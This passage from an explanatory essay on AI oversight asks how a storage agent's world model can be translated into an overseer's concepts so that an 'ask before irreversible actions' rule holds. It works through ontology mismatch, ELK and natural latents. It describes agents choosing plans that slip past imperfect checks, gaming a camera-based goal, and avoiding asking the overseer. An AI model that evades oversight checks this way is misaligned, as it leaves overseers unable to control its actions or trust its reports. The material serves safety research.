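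Pärnpuu argues that mismatches differ greatly in how hard they are to bridge. The easiest have a bridge law, a fixed statement that links a term in one theory to a term in another, as in the molecular theory of heat. The index on an ordinary disk provides something similar for files, because it lists the blocks that belong to each one. Multiple realizability is harder because one law doesn't cover every version, although more facts about the world may help. Pärnpuu thinks the hardest cases involve concepts with no logical relation to each other, such as Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass. More observations don't solve these cases, and an agent would need some understanding of both theories.

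### Plans and models that change

A check can translate every step correctly and still miss an irreversible loss. Suppose the storage agent deletes duplicate copies of the company's old designs, keeping one. It then pauses the nightly backup of the designs, which it could restart at any time. Finally, it moves the remaining copy to a cheaper disk, and it could later move the copy back. But that disk is for temporary work and is automatically cleared every Sunday, so by Monday the designs are gone and the company can't restore them.

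The head of IT could have undone each of these steps on the day the agent took it. F applies to a whole course of events, so it would return 1 if it received the complete plan, including what happens on Sunday. But a check that runs before each tool call receives only that step, sometimes with some history. History helps, as Waghmare and Sufi's replayed attacks showed, but it doesn't include what happens next. Checking the whole plan also prevents some false flags. If the agent copies an archive to a new disk and then deletes the original, a check on the deletion alone stops a plan that loses nothing.

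But checking the whole plan isn't always possible. An agent often decides on its later steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones, so there may be no complete plan to translate when it first acts.

The agent's model can also change after the overseer has approved c. Suppose c reads whether a file exists from a variable in the agent's model, and this variable is true when all of the file's blocks are in place. After further training, the agent uses the variable to represent whether the file's name appears in the folder. The two meanings usually give the same result, so nobody notices the change. The next time the agent releases a contract's blocks but leaves its name in the folder, c will indicate that the contract still exists.

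Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a similar case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They think that keeping a familiar variable while changing its meaning is as bad as discarding it, and worse if people don't notice. The rule also stays fixed while the agent learns, which adds to the problem. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* acknowledges that its expert-audited safety rules are highly reliable but don't adapt as the agent gains experience.

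Sometimes the agent's surroundings change while its concepts stay the same. Pärnpuu imagines a computer that can move only left and right along the second row of a square grid, and whose goal is to reach the right-hand end. If someone makes the top row one square longer, the grid's right-hand end becomes a square that the computer can't reach, and it is no longer obvious what the goal requires. The storage agent would have a similar problem if the company moved to a supplier whose "archive" erased everything after 90 days. A c that correctly translated "archive" as "keep" under the old contract would now cause missed flags.

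The overseer is also part of the world the agent models. Arbital points out that an agent which resolves doubts by asking its programmers must be able to identify them, so the ontology problem can return in identifying the programmers. The storage agent might represent the head of IT as whatever answers in the approvals channel. After she leaves the company, an automatic reply from her account could count as approval.

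In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano objects that whatever method the agent first used to learn what a programmer is should work again after its model changes. The objection seems right for an agent that learned the concept from evidence and keeps learning. It is less reassuring if someone linked the concept to the agent's model by hand, for example by tying approval to one account.

### Which mismatches to expect

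In each of these storage cases, a person could eventually identify the concept that caused the trouble. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches where no one could. They describe three possibilities, which differ in how likely they seem and how easily someone could find the correct translation.

The standard example is a deep change in physics. People might think in terms of solid bodies and fluids while an AI thinks of atoms and empty space, or people might use today's particle physics while an AI uses vibrating strings. Defining diamond for an agent that revises its physics is another such problem. Christiano and colleagues find these examples useful because they are simple, but they don't think such a mismatch is very likely, and they would expect translation to be relatively easy if it did occur. Scientists are unusually good at working out how new physical structures give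 rise to familiar ones, so human understanding might keep up.

An AI might instead use higher-level abstractions that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through society, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. These principles could be translated into facts about individuals, but the AI should also be good at predicting what individuals will say. A system trained to answer questions might therefore learn to give the answers a person would give instead of translating what its model represents. A storage agent of this kind might predict demand from the timing of a company's projects without representing individual documents.

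Christiano and colleagues most fear "messy" mismatches, in which a model's concepts don't fit neatly above or below human ones and people might not recognize them as concepts at all. A model might mix its beliefs about the world with habits about how to think, or reason directly from many correlations with no hierarchy. For the storage agent, "safe to release" might depend on thousands of small cues, such as the time of day when someone last opened a file and the length of its name. Some of these cues would happen to distinguish contracts from rubbish, but no list of them would define either.

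Christiano and colleagues support this fear by pointing to existing language models, in which researchers recognize some of the structures and computations but not many others. The rest may turn out to be human concepts that nobody has identified yet, or it may be alien reasoning with no short explanation. Models could also become harder to understand as they pass human abilities. Christiano and colleagues also see no reason to expect training to produce the same knowledge as human science. Training changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, while people revise their ideas through argument and experiment. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could be much easier to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

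This is an argument that messy mismatches are possible, and it gives little idea of how common they are. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, rejecting a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They also found the optimistic view plausible, and were unsure whether finding the right correspondence made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

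Some more recent work assumes the opposite. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that an exact linear translation exists for a very capable model, so that each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features. It cites many findings that models represent human concepts linearly, but finding this for some concepts doesn't establish that an exact translation exists for all of them. Measuring how human and learned concepts differ can narrow this disagreement.

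### Why search makes rare errors common

Whether it is tolerable for a translation to miss one irreversible plan in twenty depends on how the agent chooses its plans, because an agent that compares many plans may choose the one that the translation gets wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, called a general form of this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent that ranks option X highest by its own criterion. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty meant to exclude everything like it. The agent may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that avoids the penalty, because whatever made X attractive probably makes X′ attractive too.

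In the example, an AI's goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, and the programmers penalize this. As the AI becomes more capable and the programmers add more penalties, it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that the penalties don't cover, then to building a separate machine that administers heroin. Later it considers paying people to administer the drug, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it.

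According to Arbital, this pattern is foreseeable when the agent is searching for options that serve some goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to be sure they have described every relevant alternative, and the agent lacks an exact definition of what its programmers value. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because someone who forbids the centre square can check all the others. Chess is rich enough, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning and doesn't need endless corrections. Managing a company's storage meets all three conditions.

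A rule to ask first is milder than a ban, since the overseer may approve the plan. But asking takes time and she may refuse, so a flag works like a penalty for an agent that ranks plans by how much they save. Most of the happiness example concerns gaps in the list of penalties. The search can also favor plans that fall into gaps in c, and adding entries to the list does much less to close those gaps.

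Christiano, commenting on the page, largely accepts the argument but draws a different lesson. He thinks a design that maximizes one thing and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties looks "totally doomed", and he expects reasonable developers to build something else. Yudkowsky suspects the alternatives will also turn out to search for a maximum once someone works out their details. Arbital advises having the AI work within categories of approved strategies instead of allowing everything outside a list of forbidden ones. Like the tool registry's default for unknown calls, this replaces many missed flags with false ones, but it still fails if c places a harmful plan in an approved category.

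A toy calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the agent considers n irreversible plans, all of which save more than any reversible plan. The translation misses each of them with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

P(at least one missed) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The table also shows a translation that is five times as accurate.

| Plans considered (n) | 5% miss rate | 1% miss rate |
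|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 250 | More than 99.9% | 92% |

These are chances that a missed plan is available. Whether the agent takes it depends on how much the agent counts the delay from asking against a plan. Suppose it treats the delay as a loss of £200. A flagged plan that saves £5,000 then scores £4,800, so the agent prefers a missed plan that saves £4,900. For this to happen, the agent only has to prefer plans that go through without a question. It doesn't have to want to deceive anyone, or even represent the fact that the translation is wrong.

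### How far the calculation applies

If asking has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to prefer a missed plan to a flagged one. An overseer can reduce the downside by answering quickly and not counting waiting time against the agent. But developers have reasons to discourage questions. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* concedes that an agent that constantly asks for help would be unpleasant to use, and training an agent to interrupt people less may give it the preference for missed plans that the calculation assumes.

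Selection can also favour harmful plans when asking carries no penalty. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When measurements contain errors, the candidate with the best measured result is on average worse than its measurement suggests. The storage agent's score leaves out the value of the contracts, so plans that destroy them look better than they are. If the contracts take up a lot of space, an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to pick one that destroys them.

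The calculation also assumes that the agent searches over many plans. An agent that thinks of one plan and submits it to the check faces a 5% miss rate, however many other plans exist. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies the effect of selection when a language model produces N answers, an imperfect safety filter removes some, and a second model picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. The paper proves that if a share ε of answers is wrongly accepted, the chosen answer can be unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same formula as above.

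In the simulation, the filter accepted 39% of candidates that were safe and 1% that were unsafe, as shares of all candidates, and rejected the rest. The scores of unsafe candidates varied much more than those of safe ones, so a few were very high. With one candidate, 2.3% of the system's answers were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the rate near 2.3%, so the increase came from picking the highest score.

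With real language models the effect was smaller and depended on the scoring model. Wachi and colleagues gave a model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Under one scoring model, the rate of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Under another, it fell to 6.8%, because that model tended to rank the safe answers higher. So a larger search does harm when the unsafe answers that the filter misses tend to score higher than the safe ones, and can help when they don't. The storage agent is in the harmful case, because the penalty for asking gives missed plans an advantage over flagged ones. Wachi and colleagues' theory covers only candidates drawn independently. They think agents that adjust their plans in response to the check might do worse, but they haven't shown this.

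The reliability of a pass also depends on the proportion of the agent's candidate plans that are reversible. Suppose c never flags a reversible plan and misses 5% of irreversible ones. If half of the candidates are reversible, about 5% of those that pass are irreversible. If only one in a hundred is reversible, the figure is 83%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the related point that a model's answer to a mathematical problem is more likely to be wrong if it passes an imperfect check only after many failures. An overseer could therefore be suspicious of a plan that passes after forty similar plans were flagged, if she has a record of the forty.

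Errors may also be correlated, unlike in the toy calculation. If the 50 plans fall into five families, and c either misses or catches each family as a whole, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of 92%. If c misses or catches all 50 plans together, the chance is 5%. Correlation makes a miss less likely, but each miss then covers a whole family of plans, which the agent may use repeatedly.

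Second opinions from other models are also less useful when the models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models judging the same items provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test. Asking one model repeatedly is similarly limited. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as one to two independent ratings. If an overseer had several models translate each plan, they might therefore all wrongly describe a plan as harmless.

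Finally, a system that imitates people may not search in this way. If asked to save storage, it would probably suggest what IT staff usually do, such as deleting old files or archiving them, and the rule explicitly covers deletion. Choosing the best of many suggestions can still only return one the system was already able to make. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the original model produces it and on the number of attempts. If an imitator proposed discarding an encryption key once in 10,000 plans, a search through 50 plans would include that proposal about 0.5% of the time.

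Training on results could weaken this protection by making such plans more common, but it doesn't always. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained to write programs, with automatic tests that sometimes accepted wrong code. In about 12% to 14% of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so training rewarded only errors in those groups. Yet the experiment detected no sign that the models had learned to exploit the tests. Of 11 recurring wrong outputs, 9 were at least as common among the original model's wrongly accepted programs as among the trained model's. This is evidence against assuming that an agent will always learn to find the gaps in a check, though these models were writing programs and had no opportunity to avoid consulting an overseer.

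## Mapping one world model onto another

The storage company needs a function c from the agent's states to the overseer's. Developers could try to train one, but they would first want to know whether the two world models determine which function is right. Several mathematical results bear on this question, and they differ mainly in how much the agent and the overseer must already have in common.

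### A goal stated in carbon atoms

Arbital's diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent that makes diamond, is a simple case. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give it a world model that lists every atom, its type number, and the atoms bound to it. Carbon is type 6. The goal is a short program that counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The goal needs no translation because it uses the same terms as the model.

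Then the agent sees experiments showing that atoms have nuclei. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six protons in their nuclei, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and gives no formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Without a formula, the outcome depends on the agent's design. If the programmers allowed only world models made of classical atoms, the agent could never adopt the nuclear theory. According to Arbital, it would probably settle on the simplest atomic world that fits the evidence. That world would contain an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation and would assign no value to diamonds in ours.

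If the programmers instead allowed any program as a world model, the agent could learn nuclear physics, but nobody would know where in the program to look for diamonds. People would understand only the program's outputs, which are predictions of what the camera will show. A goal defined on those predictions would lead the agent to put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

A flagging criterion could lose its meaning in the same way, and the failure would be harder to notice. Suppose a rule requires the agent to ask before destroying type-6 atoms. Once the agent's model no longer contained type-6 atoms, F would return 0 for every plan, and it would look to the overseer as if the agent never needed to ask.

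A follow-up to Christiano's comment on Arbital's page calls the whole problem an artifact of the toy example. According to the follow-up, writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it looks like a dead end, so we can learn little about better designs from its failure. This is a reasonable objection to using the diamond maximizer as a guide to giving an AI its goals. It is weaker against flagging criteria, because an overseer who writes "ask before deleting files" does state a rule in terms of her own model.

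Arbital suggests restricting the agent to world models written in a language that people can search. A program could then search the model for diamond's structure, in which each thing is bound to four similar things, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. The programmers wouldn't need to know in advance how the agent represents diamond.

### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an automatic search for a structural match between two models. The agent's goal is defined in terms of an old model, O₀, but the agent now believes a new model, O₁. Both are finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves between hidden states with probabilities given by a table Tˣ. The new state then produces a sensor reading with probabilities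 given by a table A.

De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀, which has the same role as c. The agent can evaluate a new state by translating it with φ and applying the old goal, just as F(c(s′)) applies the overseer's rule. But φ assigns each new state a probability for every old state, so it doesn't have to choose a single one.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should pair off their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the pairing should be nearly exact. He expects near-matches to be common, because two good models of the same world should both resemble that world and therefore each other.

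To measure the match, he adds a second map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not exactly reverse φ. He then tests how well each model can stand in for the other. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should produce the right sensor readings. In symbols, for every action x:

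φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ  φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ  A₀φ ≈ A₁  A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each gap by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, treating the models' own tables as the true probabilities. The divergence is zero when the approximate probabilities equal the true ones, and it grows as the approximation gives less probability to things that really happen. He looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence. The search starts from random maps and makes small improvements until none of them helps. Because it can get stuck at a mediocre answer, he ran it 10 times and kept the best result.

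His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to step past either end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best φ matches new location 5 with old location 4, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

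### A flag in the corridor

De Blanc doesn't apply his map to a rule about asking, but his published figures are enough to do the calculation. Suppose the agent must ask before it enters one particular location in the old corridor. The flag score of a new location is the total probability that φ gives to flagged old ones:

score(j) = Σᵢ F(i) φ(i, j)

Here i runs over the old locations and j is the new location. These states are positions at a single moment, unlike the courses of events in S and S′.

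| New location | Matching old location | Score if old 4 is flagged | Score if old 3 is flagged | Score if old 2 is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A flag on the right end carries over exactly. With a flag on old location 3, new location 4 scores 1 but new location 3 scores only 0.496, so an agent that asks only when the score is at least 0.5 walks into it without asking. With a flag on old location 2, the same threshold would stop the agent there.

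The gap between 0.496 and 0.503 has no significance, because the corridor is symmetrical. Swapping left and right throughout de Blanc's maps would give another pair with the same total divergence. In that pair the two figures change places, and a flag on old location 3 does stop the agent at new location 3. Whether the agent asks therefore depends on which of the two equally good pairs the search happened to find.

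The sensors can't resolve this because their readings are the same everywhere between the ends. The effects of moving help with most locations. New location 2 is one step from the left end, like old location 2, and φ matches them with certainty. But new location 3 is two steps from both ends. Old location 2 is two steps from the right end and old location 3 is two steps from the left, so each matches it in only one direction. If the agent could also see a red floor in both old location 3 and new location 3, the sensor readings would favour matching those two.

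De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. His figures support this for the two end locations, but a round trip from new location 3 returns there with a probability of only 0.276. The translated predictions can also be poor. One step left from new location 4 always leads to new location 3, but multiplying out the published maps gives new location 3 a probability of 0.27 and new location 2 a probability of about 0.72.

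These are the errors of the best map De Blanc found between two corridors that differ by one location. He calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also requires both models to use the same actions and sensor readings, but the head of IT sees folder listings and the storage agent sees tables of blocks. Neither could supply a complete table of probabilities for their world model.

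The method suits irreversible actions in one respect, which is that it compares the effects of actions as well as sensor readings. A location that the agent could enter but never leave would therefore stand out in the tables, and a good φ would tend to match it with an old location with the same property.

### Accurate beliefs and correct decisions

De Blanc's search tries to reduce prediction errors whether or not they affect the flag. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) had to decide whether this was the right aim when translating the messages that trained agents send each other in cooperative games, which are lists of numbers with no dictionary. They treat a human phrase as a good translation if it gives a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation as the original message would.

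In one example of the difficulty, a speaker sees one of three shapes and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides and "many" for shapes with many. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief available but may lead her to pull the wrong lever. Translating it as "few" gives her a false belief but guarantees that she pulls the right one.

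Andreas and colleagues choose accurate beliefs because they want people to understand what the agents are doing, and they prove a limit on how much reward a listener can lose as a result. If the average divergence between the original and translated beliefs is at most D, and the reward for an action lies between 0 and 1, a listener who chooses the best action given the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward compared with a listener who shares the speaker's language.

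The same bound can apply to flags if a correct decision about whether to ask scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. D would have to be no more than 0.00005 to ensure that translation adds at most one wrong decision in 100. Even that may not protect the overseer, because if only one plan in 1,000 is irreversible, a translation could miss every irreversible plan and still be well within the one-in-100 limit. She would need a bound for irreversible plans specifically, or a reason to think that the agent's model must contain what she cares about.

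### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a reason of that kind. They ask when one party can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another party's, without knowing how the other party thinks. Suppose the overseer and the agent have each learned a model of the same data, and they agree on a way to divide some of it into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Her model explains the data with a latent variable Λ, and the agent's model uses Λ′. The result involves three conditions:

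- Agreement on observables: both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- Mediation: a latent variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. For someone who knows its value, learning X₁ doesn't change what to expect of X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either portion is enough to find it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of the particles in one portion give almost no information about those in the other.

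The theorem assumes that the models agree on the observables and that both Λ and Λ′ mediate. Under those assumptions, the overseer can be sure that Λ is a function of any such Λ′ if and only if Λ is natural. The function from Λ′ to Λ would be part of c.

To prove this, suppose Λ is natural but Λ′ doesn't determine it. Then someone who knew Λ′ could learn more about Λ by looking at X₁. Since X₂ also determines Λ, they would also learn something about X₂, which contradicts the assumption that Λ′ mediates between X₁ and X₂. So Λ′ must determine Λ.

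For the other direction, the agent could use X₁ itself as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing from seeing it again. A guarantee for every possible agent must cover this one, so Λ must be a function of X₁. The agent could also use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Let ε₁ be the error in mediation and ε₂ the error in redundancy, both measured in bits. Someone who knows Λ′ has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, so ε₂ is only about 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly and ε₁ is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees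 that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often in a batch.

Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair. An average error of this size in a flagging criterion could likewise come mostly from borderline cases, such as files with a few damaged pages.

### "This file is gone" and "this cannot be undone"

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss deletion, so we have to infer whether an overseer's concepts meet their conditions. "This file is gone" looks promising. Let X₁ be what happens when a lawyer tries to open the 2019 contracts on Monday, and X₂ what happens when an accountant tries from another computer on Friday. Either result is nearly enough to tell whether the contracts still exist in readable form. For someone who already knows whether they exist, Monday's result gives little information about Friday's,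 unless something like a week-long network fault affects both. The concept is therefore approximately natural.

It resembles one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, in which one part of a system stays the same for a long time while the rest changes unpredictably. The lasting part is approximately natural because the early and late states each reveal it and have little else in common.

The theorem implies that the storage agent has a concept from which someone could work out whether the contracts exist, but only if the agent's latent variables mediate. The concept "rarely read" doesn't mediate, because even for someone who knew that the agent classed the contracts this way, a failure to open them on Monday would be strong evidence about Friday. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that concept. An agent that learned to predict whether particular documents would open would come closer to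 meeting the condition.

The approximate guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose each attempt to open the contracts gives a misleading result 1% of the time, independently of the other. If the overseer thinks the contracts are equally likely to be readable or gone, she starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the theorem limits what remains to about 0.16 bits. If she thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that they are gone, she starts with only about 0.0114 bits and the limit is about 0.0100 bits, so the agent's concepts could carry almost no information about the loss and still satisfy the bound. She can improve the guarantee by treating many attempts as one observation, since a batch is less likely to mislead her than a single attempt.

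"This cannot be undone" is less likely to qualify. Suppose the loss is permanent if no copy of the contracts survives in the office or with the cloud supplier. Let X₁ be a search of the office and X₂ a search of the cloud. Finding a copy in the office shows that the loss is not permanent, but finding none doesn't show that it is, because there may still be a copy in the cloud. Redundancy therefore fails when the loss is permanent, which is when the overseer needs the flag. Mediation can fail as well. If someone knows that at least one copy exists, they can infer from an unsuccessful search of the office that there is one in the cloud.

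Later events might provide better observations. If the company tries to restore the contracts in March and again in June, and the loss is permanent, both attempts will fail. But before any of this happens, the agent has to decide whether to ask. It and the overseer would also need to agree on the likely results of restoration attempts by people with different means, even though nobody may ever make those attempts. A particular agent may still have a concept that corresponds to the overseer's, but she can't rely on the theorem to guarantee it.

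### Agreement that is only approximate

Wentworth and Lorell don't require the overseer and the agent to agree about everything, so the overseer can choose observations on which their expectations are similar. A reply in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* agrees that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, there should therefore be an approximate map between their concepts for that part. The reply adds the caveat that the theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always with small errors in agreement.

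*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post from the same line of work, gives a counterexample. Two agents model a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output always equals the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the opposite theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second's contains no information.

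One could reply that these agents were never close to agreeing. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is as much evidence as a fair coin landing heads 50 times in a row. Some comments on the post argue that a short but decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system, and that a sensible agent might keep the two theories separate instead of looking for one concept to cover both. The post also describes a way to construct latent variables that limits the difference between agents, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

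The example suggests that, at the storage company, an ordinary disagreement about facts can produce a mismatch in concepts. Suppose the head of IT is nearly certain that the nightly backup copies the disk exactly, while the agent is nearly certain that the backup stopped working last year. She thinks of "the archive" as one thing stored in two places, but the agent thinks of two unrelated sets of data. The agent might be right, in which case the agreement that the theorem needs would fail because the agent has better information.

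*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) also points out that exact natural latents are extremely rare. If an attempt to open a file can ever give a misleading result, every combination of results on Monday and Friday is possible, so no informative variable can be worked out with certainty both from Monday's result alone and from Friday's alone. The practical question is how small the errors in mediation and redundancy can be at the same time. The post gives a formula for variables with a joint normal distribution, in which any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, and notes that the general problem has no formula as simple.

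*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why two correlated observations might not have a shared ingredient that explains the correlation. Mutual information measures how many bits two variables have in common, but there may be no variable that carries those bits. Information theory has two standard definitions of the shared ingredient, and they give different answers.

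In their post introducing *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell also reported a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent of a looser, probabilistic kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind used in the paper. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw. The theorem about guaranteed translation doesn't depend on that proof, but without it, we don't know how many real concepts the theorem covers.

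Even where the theorem applies, it proves that a function from Λ′ to Λ exists but does not provide one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two parties would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. An overseer who knew that a correct c existed would still have to search for it among all the functions of the agent's internal state.

### Translation by weighted sums

The search becomes much easier if c consists of weighted sums, as Lang and Forré assume in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Let ξ be a complete course of events. A person's ontology turns ξ into a list of numbers λ(ξ), one for the strength of each feature she cares about, and the AI's ontology turns it into another list, λ̂(ξ). A linear ontology translation is a fixed table of weights Ψ for which

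Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ

Some of the storage company's problems fit this form. If the agent has separate features for returning a file's blocks, discarding its key and letting the lease on its disk run out, Ψ can give each of them a weight of 1. Their sum then rises above zero whenever the agent uses any of the three methods. But if λ̂(ξ) is the same for contracts and leftovers, neither Ψ nor any other c can separate them.

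Sometimes a weighted sum can't express a concept even when the agent has all the information. Suppose the company replaces its encryption keys. The agent has one feature for "the archive uses the new key" and another for "the system holds the new key instead of the old one". The archive is readable only if both are true or both are false. To represent "unreadable", a weighted sum would have to be high when exactly one feature is true and low when both or neither are, which is impossible. Adding a threshold doesn't help. The translation works only if the agent already has a feature for whether the key fits the archive.

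Lang and Forré want to infer what a person values, not flag actions. They use her ratings of an AI's behaviour, in cases where she may misunderstand what the AI did. They assume that the value she places on a course of events is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she likes that feature, and that her ratings are the same sum over the features she believes are present. Their result therefore requires Ψ to translate both the facts and her beliefs correctly. If such a Ψ exists, and the rated examples leave no ambiguity when interpreted through the AI's features, then her ratings determine her values, even if nobody knows what Ψ is.

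In one of their examples, a reviewer rates several computer programs and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. If she notices no flaws in the others, her ratings give no evidence of how much she dislikes flaws, and a scoring rule that rewards flaws fits her ratings as well as the correct one. Adding a single program with a flaw she notices removes the ambiguity, but only if whoever interprets the ratings knows which flaw she missed or has a model of her beliefs that accounts for it.

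The head of IT could be in the same position if the company used her judgements to train c. Suppose she reviews the agent's past actions by checking the folder listing. If the agent has overwritten the contracts but kept their file names, she will label the action harmless. A developer who knew that she had checked only the listing could interpret her label as a judgement about the listing. If the developer instead took it as a fact about the files, they would be training c to predict what she would believe (a human simulator). The rule needs a c that reports what the agent's model represents (a direct translator). The simulator and the translator would give the same answers on every action whose results she could check correctly.

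## Asking the agent whether an action can be undone

The head of IT could let the agent do the translating. Before a plan went ahead, she would ask whether the company could get its data back afterwards, and the agent would use its own predictions to answer in words she understands. Nobody would have to write c down, because the agent would apply it each time it answered. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get answers like these, and much of it starts from a thought experiment about a vault.

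### The vault and its reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it.

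Extra cameras help, but a better planner may fool those too. The predictor itself is another source of evidence, because if it correctly forecasts the picture from a hijacked camera, something in its computation must reflect the hijacking. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly where people can't tell.

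To see how this could fail, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator, the reporter they want, finds the point that holds the diamond and looks up which of the person's values covers that point. It fills in the person's variables with what she ought to believe, given everything the predictor has worked out.

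The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the action sequence to work out what a person would answer, so it reports that the diamond is safe when the camera shows a recording. The simulator and the translator both fit every training example, because people could tell what had happened in each. If people had mislabeled even a few examples, the simulator would reproduce their mistakes and fit the labels better than the translator.

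### The same difference in symbols

Christiano has also stated the two reporters as formulas, using the S, S′ and c of the earlier sections. Let P be the probability that the overseer gives to each course of events s before she sees any evidence, and P′ the agent's probability for each s′. Let ω be the evidence, such as a video or a folder listing. O(s) is the evidence her model predicts if s happens, and O′(s′) is the evidence the agent's model predicts if s′ happens. Finally, Answer(q, p) is the right answer to question q for someone whose beliefs about S are the probabilities p. Then:

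HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer updates the human's prior beliefs on the visible evidence. IntendedAnswer updates the agent's beliefs on the same evidence, then uses c to translate the result into the human's terms.

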